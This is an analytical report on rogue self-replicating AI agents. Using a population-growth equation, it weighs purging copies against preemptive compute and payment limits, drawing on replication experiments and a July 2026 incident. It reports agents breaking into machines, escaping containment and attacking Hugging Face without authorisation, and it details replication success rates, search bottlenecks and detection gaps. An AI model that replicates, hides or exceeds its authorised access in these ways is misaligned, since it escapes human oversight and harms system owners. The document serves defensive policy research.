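# Purging rogue AI agents or limiting their resources in advance: which replication parameters decide the choice

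## The two responses and the population model that compares them

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that can plan and carry out tasks on a computer by itself, including tasks that reach other people's computers. A rogue copy is a running agent that no one authorised and that can help start further copies. A stolen file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) does not count as a rogue copy, because it does nothing until a person or program loads and runs it.

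Researchers worry about rogue copies because they could multiply. One agent gets onto a second machine and starts another agent there, the new agent does the same, and soon shutting down any single machine would not stop them all.

A government or company with a limited budget can prepare for rogue AI agents in two broad ways. Purging means finding and shutting down rogue copies after they appear. Preemptive limits are controls on compute (processing power) and payments, in force before anyone knows of a rogue copy, that make copies harder to start or sustain. A sensible government would probably do some of each, but it is harder to decide where the next million dollars would do more good. That depends on how often rogue copies get started, how fast they replicate, what they cost to run and how quickly they disappear.

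### Who does the work, and when the bill arrives

Purging starts when somebody notices odd traffic or an unexplained bill and works out that an AI agent is behind it. They then trace the other copies and get the owner of each machine to switch it off. This work would fall to security staff at cloud providers, AI developers (who can cancel stolen access keys), national cyber agencies and police.

Rehearsals already show some of the difficulty of purging rogue agents. For RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the US National Security Council's Principals Committee during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and they found that identifying who was behind the attack was a key need for any international response. A purge may also have to cross borders. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a test by the security lab Palisade Research in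 which an agent moved between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and left a copy in each, so anyone purging that lineage would have to deal with four legal systems.

In a November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, and that purpose-built "hunter/killer" AI remains speculative. This is a reason not to rely on purging, but it concerns the worst case and applies much less to a purge that begins when there are a dozen copies.

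Most of the cost of purging comes after an event, but some has to come earlier because hiring and training a team only after the event would delay the response. The response delay, L, is the time from the first rogue copy to the start of effective purging. Copies can multiply throughout this delay.

Preemptive limits are more like routine administration. Cloud providers check who their customers are and investigate accounts that rent a lot of computing power with untraceable money. Payment firms refuse or report suspicious transfers. Regulators write the rules and carry out inspections, and some proposals call for records of where the most powerful chips are. These measures impose a burden every day, even in years when no rogue copy appears, and part of it falls on honest customers.

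The same tool can also be introduced too late to count as preemptive. In the "Rogue Replication Timeline" (Ånestrand, 2025), a fictional scenario that branches off from the better-known *AI 2027*, governments hurriedly assemble teams to track and neutralise rogue AIs while they start building systems to monitor compute. Thorough customer checks become compulsory for cloud providers only in early 2027, when about a million rogue AIs are running. Many of them get round the checks by hacking, or by paying and deceiving people into helping. The checks fall short partly because the rogue AIs already have money and human accomplices when the checks begin. The scenario is fiction, so it provides very little evidence, but the order of events is plausible.

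### Where the scenario comes from, and whether it has happened

The current version of the scenario comes from "The Rogue Replication Threat Model", published in November 2024 by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's 2024 work for the central claim that replication would let AI systems operate beyond human control and oversight, whereas other dangerous capabilities mostly amplify existing risks. A system that succeeded in replicating could spread across the world's infrastructure, hide its activity and resist shutdown.

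*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares METR's earlier threat model, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, with similar threat models from OpenAI and DeepMind, and finds that they share the same few abilities. The system has to acquire resources. It also has to replicate, which includes copying its own weights out of its developer's storage (exfiltration) and adapting to its new surroundings. It may also improve itself. The first two abilities are almost all that matters for comparing purging with limits, because a population can grow even if no copy is more capable than the last.

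*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research's paper on the experiments mentioned above, distinguishes between deliberate release by people and replication that an agent starts on its own. The paper treats deliberate release as the nearer danger, because every model that completed its replication test is publicly available and even poorly funded people may soon be able to use one. Replication that an agent starts on its own faces additional barriers, and current systems may not yet have any lasting motivation to replicate.

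As of November 2026, nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining population of rogue copies, but several incidents have come close enough that they need to be distinguished from one. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts rogue behaviour into types and says two have already occurred, with agents breaking into systems without authorization and breaking out of the environments meant to contain them. His main example is the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 by agents that OpenAI was running. He considers full escape still hypothetical.

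The AI company Anthropic published a study of self-replication on 12 October 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that small models may be months away from replicating on household gadgets such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, and that stronger models completed the whole replication sequence in simplified tests. Those tests left out some of the security steps, and Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that Anthropic did not demonstrate a fully autonomous rogue system spreading across real household devices.

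TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes Google's researchers finding criminals using software that automatically finds flaws, writes code to exploit them and launches it. But these tools attack on behalf of an operator, and TechRadar reports no case of one starting further copies of itself and continuing to run without the criminals who set it up.

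An absence of reports is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a few inconspicuous copies might go unnoticed. The equation below shows how new lineages arising at a low, steady rate can sustain such a small population indefinitely.

### Building the equation

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) adapt a basic growth equation from ecology to populations of AI agents. They focus mainly on agents that cooperate, where the chance of success rises with population size. Their simpler case, in which every agent works alone, is enough to compare purging with resource limits.

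N(t) is the number of rogue copies at time t. Crawley and Tanaka count only active AI systems, not the machines or processes involved, which prevents much double counting. A controller with a dozen internal subagents counts as one unit if they act as one system. Renting a new server or copying weights to it does not increase N until another active system exists there that can help create more.

Each copy tries to start others. The replication time, τ (tau), is the average length of one attempt, including the search for somewhere to run the new copies. The attempt success, q, is the probability that an attempt works. The yield, κ (kappa), is the average number of copies that a successful attempt adds. On average, N copies make N attempts during an interval of length τ, qN of them succeed, and the population gains κqN copies.

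Copies also disappear. They exhaust their compute budgets, lose access to a machine, or run into somebody who shuts them down. Crawley and Tanaka write μ (mu) for the fraction of existing copies lost during one interval of length τ, so the loss is μN. Gains minus losses give their equation for independent agents:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The expected population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller.

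Defenders work by the calendar, so it helps to put everything in days. Dividing both sides by τ turns the gain term into the replication rate, b = κq/τ, the number of new copies per existing copy per day. (This holds when money is not the constraint. A copy that has to earn its keep before it can expand will replicate more slowly.) The loss term becomes the removal rate, r = μ/τ, the fraction of copies shut down or lost per day. A copy's average life is then 1/r days. The equation is now

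dN/dt = (b − r)N

Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt takes one day, works one time in ten and adds one copy when it works. Then b = 1 × 0.10/1 = 0.10 per day. If a fifth of the copies are lost each day, r = 0.20 per day and the average copy lasts five days. The population shrinks because r exceeds b.

The change of units alters how one reads the threshold. In Crawley and Tanaka's version, τ drops out of the condition for growth and affects only how fast the population grows or shrinks. That is right if losses happen per attempt, for instance because each break-in carries a fixed risk of setting off an alarm, but wrong if an investigator finds a given copy after about five days however busy it has been. Halving the attempt in the example to twelve hours doubles b to 0.20 in both cases. With a fixed risk per attempt, r also doubles, to 0.40, and the population still shrinks. With a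 fixed risk per day, r stays at 0.20 and the population stops shrinking. Real losses are surely a mixture of the two, and nobody has published the proportions.

(One technical caution about the conversion: when attempts are long, μ = rτ is no longer literally the share of copies that vanish during one. At r = 0.20 and a five-day attempt, rτ equals 1, but the share of the original copies gone after five days is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.)

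Crawley and Tanaka's equation starts from a population that already exists. If N is zero it stays at zero forever, which leaves out escapes, thefts and deliberate releases. The creation rate, c, covers these: it is the number of new rogue lineages started per day from outside the rogue population. If each lineage begins as a single copy, the full equation is

dN/dt = c + (b − r)N

### Two solutions and a threshold

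The growth threshold is b = r. The expected rogue population grows by its own replication when b is larger than r, but replication cannot keep up with losses when b is smaller.

Take removal faster than replication first. The population then moves towards the level at which new arrivals exactly replace net losses. Setting dN/dt to zero gives

N = c/(r − b)

With c = 1 a day, b = 0.10 and r = 0.20, the population is 1/0.10, or 10 copies. If the removal rate r falls by 45%, to 0.11, the population rises tenfold to 1/0.01, or 100 copies.

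Following one lineage shows why. At r = 0.20, each copy makes on average half a further copy (0.10/0.20) before it stops running, so the whole lineage, including the founder, averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 copies. At r = 0.11, each copy makes 0.91 further copies on average, and the lineage averages 11. Each copy also runs for longer, about nine days instead of five. Together, these effects raise the lineage's total running time from 10 copy-days to 100.

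When replication is faster than removal, there is no level at which the population settles by itself. Starting from zero, the solution is

N(t) = [c/(b − r)] × (e^((b − r)t) − 1)

which is exponential growth at the rate b − r. With b = 0.10 and r = 0.05, the growing part doubles about every fourteen days. Exactly at the threshold, the population rises in a straight line, by c copies a day.

The following figures are illustrative arithmetic, all with c = 1 a day, b = 0.10 and no copies at the start.

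| Removal rate r | Average life of a copy | Copies after 30 days | After 100 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 days | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.11 | 9 days | 26 | 63 | 97 |
| 0.10 | 10 days | 30 | 100 | 365 |
| 0.05 | 20 days | 70 | 2,900 | 1.7 billion |

In the middle two rows, the population that will level off at 100 and the one that will never level off differ by four copies after a month, so counting copies at that point is a poor way to tell them apart. Doing so would take either a long wait or separate measurements of b and r.

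The last figure in the table is unrealistic, because something would stop the growth long before it. The reachable pool, K, is the largest number of copies that the compute open to them can support. If K were 100,000, the population in the bottom row would reach it after about 170 days. Crawley and Tanaka assume that nothing runs short, and note that otherwise the yield κ should depend on N. One simple way to model this is to let κ fall linearly to zero as N approaches K. Leaving aside the small contribution of new lineages, the population then levels off at K(1 − r/b), which is half of K when b = 0.10 and r = 0.05. Removal therefore still reduces the population when r is less than b, though leaving half of K in place is a poor result.

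Ånestrand's story follows roughly this curve, with about 100,000 rogue AIs in November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year, as bottlenecks begin to slow growth. November 2026 has arrived without any public sign of the 100,000. Palisade's public simulator instead assumes an unlimited supply of targets and chains together the replication times and success rates from the lab's tests. The Decoder reports that one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models produced 13,000 simulated replicas in twelve hours. Palisade's researchers call this an upper limit, since the test machines had weak defences and the agents knew which machines to attack.

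### What each response changes

Purging raises r by adding to the losses that expired credentials and empty accounts would cause anyway, but only after the response delay. Preemptive limits affect several parameters. Making suitable machines harder to find lengthens τ and lowers q, and both changes reduce b. Closing off part of the world's compute reduces K. A copy that cannot pay its running cost k, the daily price of its compute, shuts down, which adds to r. Limits may also reduce c, if the people who would deliberately release an agent need rented machines to do it. On stolen machines k is close to zero, so payment controls have little effect.

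In the earlier example of 100 copies, with c = 1, b = 0.10 and r = 0.11, any of three changes would bring the population down to 10. Purging could raise removal from 11% to 20% a day. Limits could cut replication by nine-tenths, from 0.10 to 0.01. Or something could cut new lineages from one a day to one every ten days. Subtracting a given amount from b has the same effect on the settled population as adding that amount to r. The choice therefore depends on what each change would require and whether anyone can achieve it.

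If b is greater than r, however, cutting c only delays the growth, and a small improvement in r or b slows it without ending it. Spending on these measures only gains time until the total effort is large enough to bring r above b.

### What the equation leaves out

Every copy in the equation has the same b and r. Crawley and Tanaka make a slightly looser assumption, that the population is a mix of different agents whose proportions stay fixed as it grows. Even this may not hold, because according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, copies that evade detection better or make money more efficiently will displace the others.

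The average removal rate can be misleading. Suppose one new lineage appears each day, and 99 in every 100 face r = 0.20 as before, while the hundredth is better at hiding and faces r = 0.09. The average removal rate across new lineages is about 0.199, which is above b = 0.10, so the equation predicts a steady ten copies. But the evasive strain's removal rate is below b, so it keeps growing and outnumbers the rest after about eight months. Purging makes this worse in one respect, because it removes the copies that are easy to find and leaves the evasive ones.

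The equation also leaves out cooperation, which would let b rise with N and so make a large population dangerous even when a small one dies out.

The model also leaves out chance. N is an expected number, and when there are only a few copies the actual number can differ greatly from it. In the standard theory of random birth and death, where copies are added one at a time and live independently, a lineage that starts from one copy eventually dies out with probability r/b when b is greater than r. With b = 0.10 and r = 0.05, half of all lineages die out even though the expected population grows exponentially. With r = 0.09, nine in ten do, and ten in a row would die out by chance about a third of the time. A defender who had seen ten outbreaks die out might reasonably but wrongly believe that copies were being removed faster than they were being made.

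## Replication time and success rate: how fast copies make copies

Since ten outbreaks can die out by luck, a defender needs another way to tell whether rogue copies are multiplying faster than they disappear. Researchers can measure the replication rate b directly by putting an AI agent on a test network and recording how often it manages to copy itself and how long copying takes.

The length of an attempt (τ), its chance of success (q) and the number of copies a success adds (κ) affect growth only through b = κq/τ. An agent that takes two hours per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time adds 0.4 copies an hour. So does an agent that takes one hour and succeeds 40% of the time, or one that takes four hours, succeeds 80% of the time and adds two copies per success. Working out whether removal is keeping up therefore requires both the success rate and the time per attempt.

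A copy takes an average of 1/b, or τ/(κq), to add one more copy, including time spent on failed attempts. The population grows only if a copy's average life, 1/r, is longer than this.

### What "replication time" can mean

People use "replication time" for at least three different things, and mixing them up can change the answer by a factor of a hundred.

Self-replication sometimes means only the copying step, in which an agent moves a model onto a machine it can already use and gets it running. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* discusses an early Fudan University study of this step, in which two models made running copies of themselves on a separate filesystem in 50% and 90% of trials. The models did not have to find a machine or break into one.

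A whole attempt includes the search for a machine, the break-in and the copying. This is what τ measures.

"Replication time" can also mean the population's doubling time, which depends on τ, the success rate q and the rate at which copies are removed. With one-hour attempts, q = 0.33 and no losses, the population doubles in about 2.1 hours. If q falls to 0.06, doubling takes 11.6 hours. If q stays at 0.33 but defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.30 per hour, doubling takes 23 hours.

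Taking τ from a demonstration can also mislead, because demonstrations usually give the time a successful attempt took, whereas τ is an average that includes failures. Suppose a success takes 50 minutes and one attempt in three works. If failed attempts end after ten minutes, τ is about 23 minutes and a copy has to survive for 70 minutes to replace itself. If failures take three hours, τ is about 137 minutes and the copy has to survive for nearly seven hours.

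### Palisade's measurements

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which Palisade Research published in May 2026, has the most useful measurements of q, because its agents had to break into a machine as well as copy a model onto it. In each of more than 1,000 experiments, an agent on one machine received a single prompt telling it to attack another. The target ran a web application with one easy flaw the researchers had planted. The agent had to find the flaw, obtain a login, take control of the machine, and install a model and the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success when the newly installed model answered queries.

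Many models refused the task in some runs. Palisade's headline rates exclude those runs, but readers can use the counts to recalculate the rates with them included.

| Model doing the work | Model installed | Working replicas | Share of non-refusing runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 | 81% (of 36) | 73% (of 40) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 | 33% (of 36) | 15% (of 82) |
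| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own copy | 16 | 33% (of 48) | 27% (of 59) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own copy | 9 | 19% (of 47) | 7% (of 124) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second hop | Its own copy | 10 | 9% (of 114) | 9% (of 114) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third hop | Its own copy | 6 | 6% (of 94) | 1% (of 421) |

The Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The number after the hyphen in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters (individual weights). At the second and third hops, a replica from an earlier success attacked a new target.

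Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, the figure people tend to quote, is the wrong q for a growing population. Opus runs on its developer's servers and had no access to its own weights, so Palisade had it install Qwen3.5-122B instead. If it had founded a rogue lineage, every later copy would have been a Qwen model with Qwen's success rate, and Opus's q would have affected only the copies it made itself. Palisade included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to estimate an upper bound on what open-weight models will manage as they catch up, which is a sensible use of the 81%.

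The definition of success is also a little generous here, because a model that answers queries is not yet a rogue copy. Somebody or something still has to start an agent that looks for the next target, and in most runs Palisade's own software did this. In a stricter variant, where the agent that installed the replica also had to launch the next attack, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs, or 6%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. At one hour per attempt, a copy would need to survive for more than two days at the lowest rate, or five hours at the highest, to expect one success.

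Every copy has the same weights, and the targets at each hop had different flaws, so the fall from 19% to 9% to 6% does not show that copies get worse with each generation. Agents gained full control of the target in 94% of second-hop runs and 96% of non-refusing third-hop runs. After that, they mostly failed at starting the helper agent that does the copying, moving the weights, or getting the new model to run. A better test would use the same target at every hop.

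Whether to count refusals depends on who starts the lineage. A person who releases an agent on purpose can retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing, so the higher success rates, which exclude refusals, apply. An unmodified model that starts replicating by itself would presumably refuse some attempts. Palisade's refusal rates are a poor guide to how often, because the same model refused in 62% of runs at the first hop, none at the second and 78% at the third.

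### What has improved, and what nobody tested

Success rates rose quickly between model generations. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working replica in 2 of 36 runs, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 29 of 36. GPT-5 succeeded in none of its 47 runs, and GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded in 12 of 36. Among small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B failed in all 25 of its non-refusing runs, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 4 of 31. Any value of q from early 2026 is probably too low by now.

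Nearly all of the improvement within the Claude family was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but then usually failed to move the weights. So these figures show models getting much better at installing large pieces of software on unfamiliar machines. They reveal very little about how fast models are improving at breaking into machines that someone has tried to protect, because the targets were so easy to break into that even the older model always succeeded.

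Palisade's targets had no web application firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection. Logins were stored in places where real applications rarely keep them. Each target had a suitable graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models) and enough disk space, which few servers on the open internet have. The researchers named the machine to attack in the prompt and did not test whether an agent could find such machines itself. They think finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with GPUs is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

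The same paper cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, that measured self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This longer series suggests that q is climbing fast, but the 60% figure should not go into the growth equation without adjustment. RepliBench, the test suite that Black, Stickland and colleagues built at the institute, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, copying onto new compute and persisting there, and scores 86 tasks separately. An agent that passed each of four stages 60% of the time would complete all four only 13% of the time.

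RepliBench scores can also allow several tries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If tries are independent, a 7% chance of success on each is enough for an even chance over ten. A rogue copy could also keep trying, but each try takes time, and τ/(κq) already includes that time.

### How long a copy has to survive

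Palisade found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. One demonstration chained three replications across real servers in 2 hours 41 minutes, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives an average of about 50 minutes per successful hop. That chain is close to a best case because all three hops worked, which would happen about one time in 27 at a 33% success rate.

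If an attempt takes one hour and each success adds one copy (κ = 1), then at q = 0.06, the rate for Claude Opus 4, a copy has to survive for about 17 hours (1/0.06) to replace itself. At q = 0.33 it has to survive for 3 hours, and at q = 0.81 for 1.2 hours. If these figures held outside the laboratory, purging would have to work within hours and would probably fail.

Replication time also includes the search for a usable server. No experiment has measured how long an agent takes to find one on the open internet, so this section uses five days as an example. The search would take about that long if checking a candidate took five minutes and one candidate in 1,440 was usable.

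| Attempt success q | One-hour attempt, target known | Five-day search before every attempt | Five-day search, then retries on the same target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 17 hours | 84 days | 5.7 days |
| 0.33 | 3 hours | 15 days | 5.1 days |
| 0.81 | 1.2 hours | 6 days | 5.1 days |

(These are illustrative calculations with κ = 1. They treat copies as arriving evenly over time, which is slightly too generous to the copies, because an agent that someone shuts down halfway through an attempt gets nothing for the work. If every attempt lasts exactly τ and pays off only at the end, the required survival is τ/ln(1 + κq). At q = 0.81 this gives 1.7 hours instead of 1.2, and 8.5 days instead of 6. At low success rates it makes almost no difference.)

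Five days of searching makes the required survival time in the third column 121 times longer, whatever the success rate. By comparison, the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 shortens it by a factor of 13.5. Once the search takes days, speeding up the part that Palisade timed would hardly matter. Cutting the copying and break-in from an hour to half an hour would reduce τ from 121 hours to 120.5.

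The last column assumes that a failed attempt was bad luck rather than a sign of an unsuitable target, so the copy can retry the machine it has already found instead of searching again. The average time per new copy is then the search time plus τ₀/q, where τ₀ is the hour spent on each try. Success rates hardly matter in this case, because even 17 tries add less than a day. Palisade's logs support this assumption for failures during copying, which typically happened because the agent ran out of room for text in its working memory or because a file transfer took too long. Failures to break into a well-defended machine would surely recur more often.

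The search time determines whether defenders have hours or weeks, and it is the part of τ that nobody has measured. The paper cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. That is far too slow against a copy that makes another in three hours, but not obviously too slow against one that needs 15 days.

Five days is not a safe guess either. Ordinary scanning software can check addresses much faster than an AI agent can, copies could share lists of targets, and a person deliberately releasing an agent could give it a list at the start. Any of these could cut the search to minutes, at least for the first few generations. But copies would take over the easiest machines first, so the search would get longer as the population grew.

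### A worm that had to look around

The closest thing to a measured search comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 preprint by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues. (A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help.) In each of 15 runs, they released an agent for seven days on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The agent had no prior knowledge of the network's layout or flaws, and it used an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU.

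On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4. The longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven. A copy could also run on a machine without a GPU by sending its queries to a copy on a machine that had one.

The worm grew from one copy to about 20 in a week, an average growth rate of ln(20.4)/7, or 0.43 per day. Nobody was removing copies, so this is also a rough estimate of b. It corresponds to a doubling time of 1.6 days and a required survival of 2.3 days. The early rate was probably higher, since fewer uninfected machines were left as the worm spread.

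A copy that had to survey its surroundings took days to do what Palisade's agents did in about an hour. Searching is only one possible reason, because the flaws were also more varied, the model was small, and the agents shared limited computing power. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that one hour is a good general value for τ.

Replication could be much slower still on the open internet. Every machine on the test network had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this density is artificial and that they did not test whether the worm could find sparse targets. They also deployed no active defences. But they left out features that would hide the worm, so their estimate is less of an upper limit than it might seem.

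κ can also behave oddly when agents share what they find. In one design, an agent that found a password shared it with all the others, so one break-in could open several machines. The growth equation can represent this with a higher κ or q, but each copy's success then depends on what the other copies have found, so the assumption that copies work independently starts to fail.

### Slow replication on cheap devices

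The scarcity of GPU servers would matter less if a model could run on ordinary household electronics. Zhou and Freeman (2026) examine this possibility in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the Anthropic study of 12 October. They expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days.

In one of the study's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In a separate test, the researchers divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 cheap Android TV boxes. It ran at 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a short word or part of one), which is several times slower than a person reads. volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* explains that no single box could hold the model. A replicator of this kind would have to capture 15 boxes for each new copy. If each captured box counts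 as a success, κ is 1/15.

The researchers tested the full replication sequence on eight simulated Android devices that could be entered without a password. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices. This is a more extreme form of the problem with Claude Opus 4.6, because the model that did the work was different from the model that was copied. Nothing in the test suggests that the smaller model could have continued the replication.

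Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps one at a time, including setting up a model on new hardware, but made mistakes when combining them. The researchers had provided a way to get help from a larger model, but Tom's Hardware reports that the smaller models could not use it meaningfully.

Surprisingly, Palisade's agents running Qwen3.6-27B completed a whole attempt a third of the time, probably because of the test conditions. The model ran on a data-centre GPU, attacked one ordinary server at a time and handed the copying to a fresh agent so that it would not fill its context window. Guan and colleagues went further and built software that feeds a small model the right information at each stage, which they think makes up for much of what the model lacks. A small model's q therefore depends partly on the software around it, and a test with basic software may underestimate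 what a determined person could release.

At the speed of the TV boxes, setting up a model on a new host would take an estimated 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. The smaller model's set-up succeeded 45% of the time, or 61% to 84% when it passed notes to the next generation. At these rates, a copy of the smaller model would have to survive on average between 33 hours (28/0.84) and 4.7 days (51/0.45) to replace itself, and without losses the number of copies would double in about one to three days. These times are minimums because they leave out finding a host, breaking in and transferring the weights.

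If each generation leaves better notes for the next, q rises over time, and a population that starts below the growth threshold could cross it. Better notes could also shorten τ, since a slow model spends most of those 28 hours working out what to do. Tom's Hardware points out that malware could use conventional code for routine steps and call on an AI only when something unexpected happens.

Its calculation puts the work of infecting two million devices at about 6,300 agent-years, but the agents would work at the same time, so the infection could take far less calendar time. Two million devices could hold about 133,000 copies of the model that needs fifteen devices per copy. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings, or 51 days at three days each, if nobody removes any copies and the targets do not run out.

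Outside experts disagree about how seriously to take the study. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called it an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". The charge of exaggeration seems fair for the warning that small models may be able to replicate within months. Zhou and Freeman extend a trend in general AI capability to project that small models will match GLM-5.2's capability by the end of 2026, but that trend may not track the skill of chaining these steps together. The charge fits the measurements less well, since most of them make the threat look rather weak. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the researchers consider their result an upper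 bound on real-world success because of the missing password.

### When a slower attempt stops growth

Slowing replication attempts, for example by making vulnerable machines harder to find, helps to stop a rogue population only if copies face some risk of loss per day. When every loss comes from a fixed risk per attempt, the growth threshold does not depend on τ.

With both kinds of loss in the equation, one can work out how slow attempts have to be. Let m be the chance that an attempt ends in the loss of the copy making it, and let r₀ be the fraction of copies that disappear each day for other reasons. The growth rate is then

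(κq − m)/τ − r₀

If r₀ is above zero, there is a longest attempt that the population can afford:

τ = (κq − m)/r₀

With κ = 1, q = 0.33, m = 0.10 and r₀ = 0.10 per day, the longest attempt that can sustain the population is 0.23/0.10, or 2.3 days. The population would grow explosively with one-hour attempts but shrink by about 5% a day if each attempt included a five-day search. If purging were half as fast (r₀ = 0.05 per day), this limit would double to 4.6 days, and five-day searches would still be just long enough to stop growth.

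Hiding or securing the easy targets is therefore worth much more when someone also keeps removing copies. Without removal, a fivefold increase in search time only delays growth, and the population takes about five times as long to reach the same size. An analyst who assumes that all losses scale with the number of attempts will miss this interaction and undervalue both measures.

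## Removal rate and response delay: what purging can achieve

How fast defenders can remove copies depends on several jobs, which often fall to different people.

### From a strange signal to a dead copy

To purge a copy, defenders first have to detect it and identify it as a rogue AI agent, not a human intruder, a faulty script or one of the company's own agents. They also need the power to shut it down, which they already have if they own the machine but which takes time to get if they have to persuade its owner or a court in another country. Then they have to stop it from coming back.

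A copy lasts, on average, as long as it takes to detect it, identify it and get access to it. If detection takes ten days and the other two steps take one day each, the average copy lasts twelve days, so the removal rate r is 1/12, or 0.083 per day. Halving the identification time raises r by only 4%, to 0.087, while halving the detection time raises it by 71%, to 0.143. If the replication rate b is 0.10 per day, only the faster detection makes the population shrink.

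(Lifetimes built up in stages like this do not follow a constant daily risk, but the growth threshold stays the same because it depends only on the average life.)

Purging achieves less when removed copies start running again. If a fraction f of them soon do, the effective removal rate is r(1 − f). At r = 0.20 and f = 0.6, this is 0.08, so a population with b = 0.10 would keep growing even though defenders shut down a fifth of it every day.

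### What ordinary intruders suggest about detection

Nobody has measured how long a rogue copy goes unnoticed. The best substitute is dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends inside an organisation before anyone detects it. Google's security firm Mandiant publishes the median each year for the break-ins it investigates. Fixed Intel reports that this median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023. It then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026).

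If every intruder faced the same daily chance of detection, a median detection time of 14 days would mean a detection rate of ln(2)/14, or 0.05 per day, and an average of 20 days unnoticed. The experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built grew at a rate of about 0.43 per day, so detection would have to be almost nine times faster to match that growth.

The removal and replication rates are closer for the copy in the earlier five-day search example, which needs about 15 days to make another (b of about 0.065). Detection with a 14-day median is too slow to stop it, but the 10-day median of 2023 (0.069 per day) would be just fast enough if the other jobs took no time.

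Rogue copies could be harder to detect than these intruders. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), 14% of victims learned of the break-in from the attackers, who often wanted a ransom. A rogue copy would have little reason to announce itself. The median also leaves out intruders whom nobody found. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, where the intruders aim to stay hidden. That corresponds to a detection rate of about 0.006 per day.

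Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that spies install on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average in Mandiant's cases. Kutscher notes that BRICKSTORM routinely survives standard clean-up, partly because such equipment cannot run ordinary security software. But an AI model needs far more computing power than BRICKSTORM does, and network equipment has too little storage to run a large model. A hijacked GPU server suits a model much better, but its owner is more likely to notice the load.

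Detection inside an AI company may be quicker. A METR researcher who had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's defences estimated that the company would catch a model doing meaningful rogue work within days or at most weeks (80,000 Hours, *Landmark new METR report*, 2026).

### How removal went in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of people trying to stop AI agents that were out of control. OpenAI had launched all of the agents itself to test their hacking skills, so they were not a self-replicating population and the incident provides no estimate of b. But it shows how long the different parts of removal can take. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

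| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert at OpenAI, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software server, and rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's machines |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
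| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Another alert reaches OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 23 July | OpenAI's teams report that all work using the main model's family has stopped |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model |

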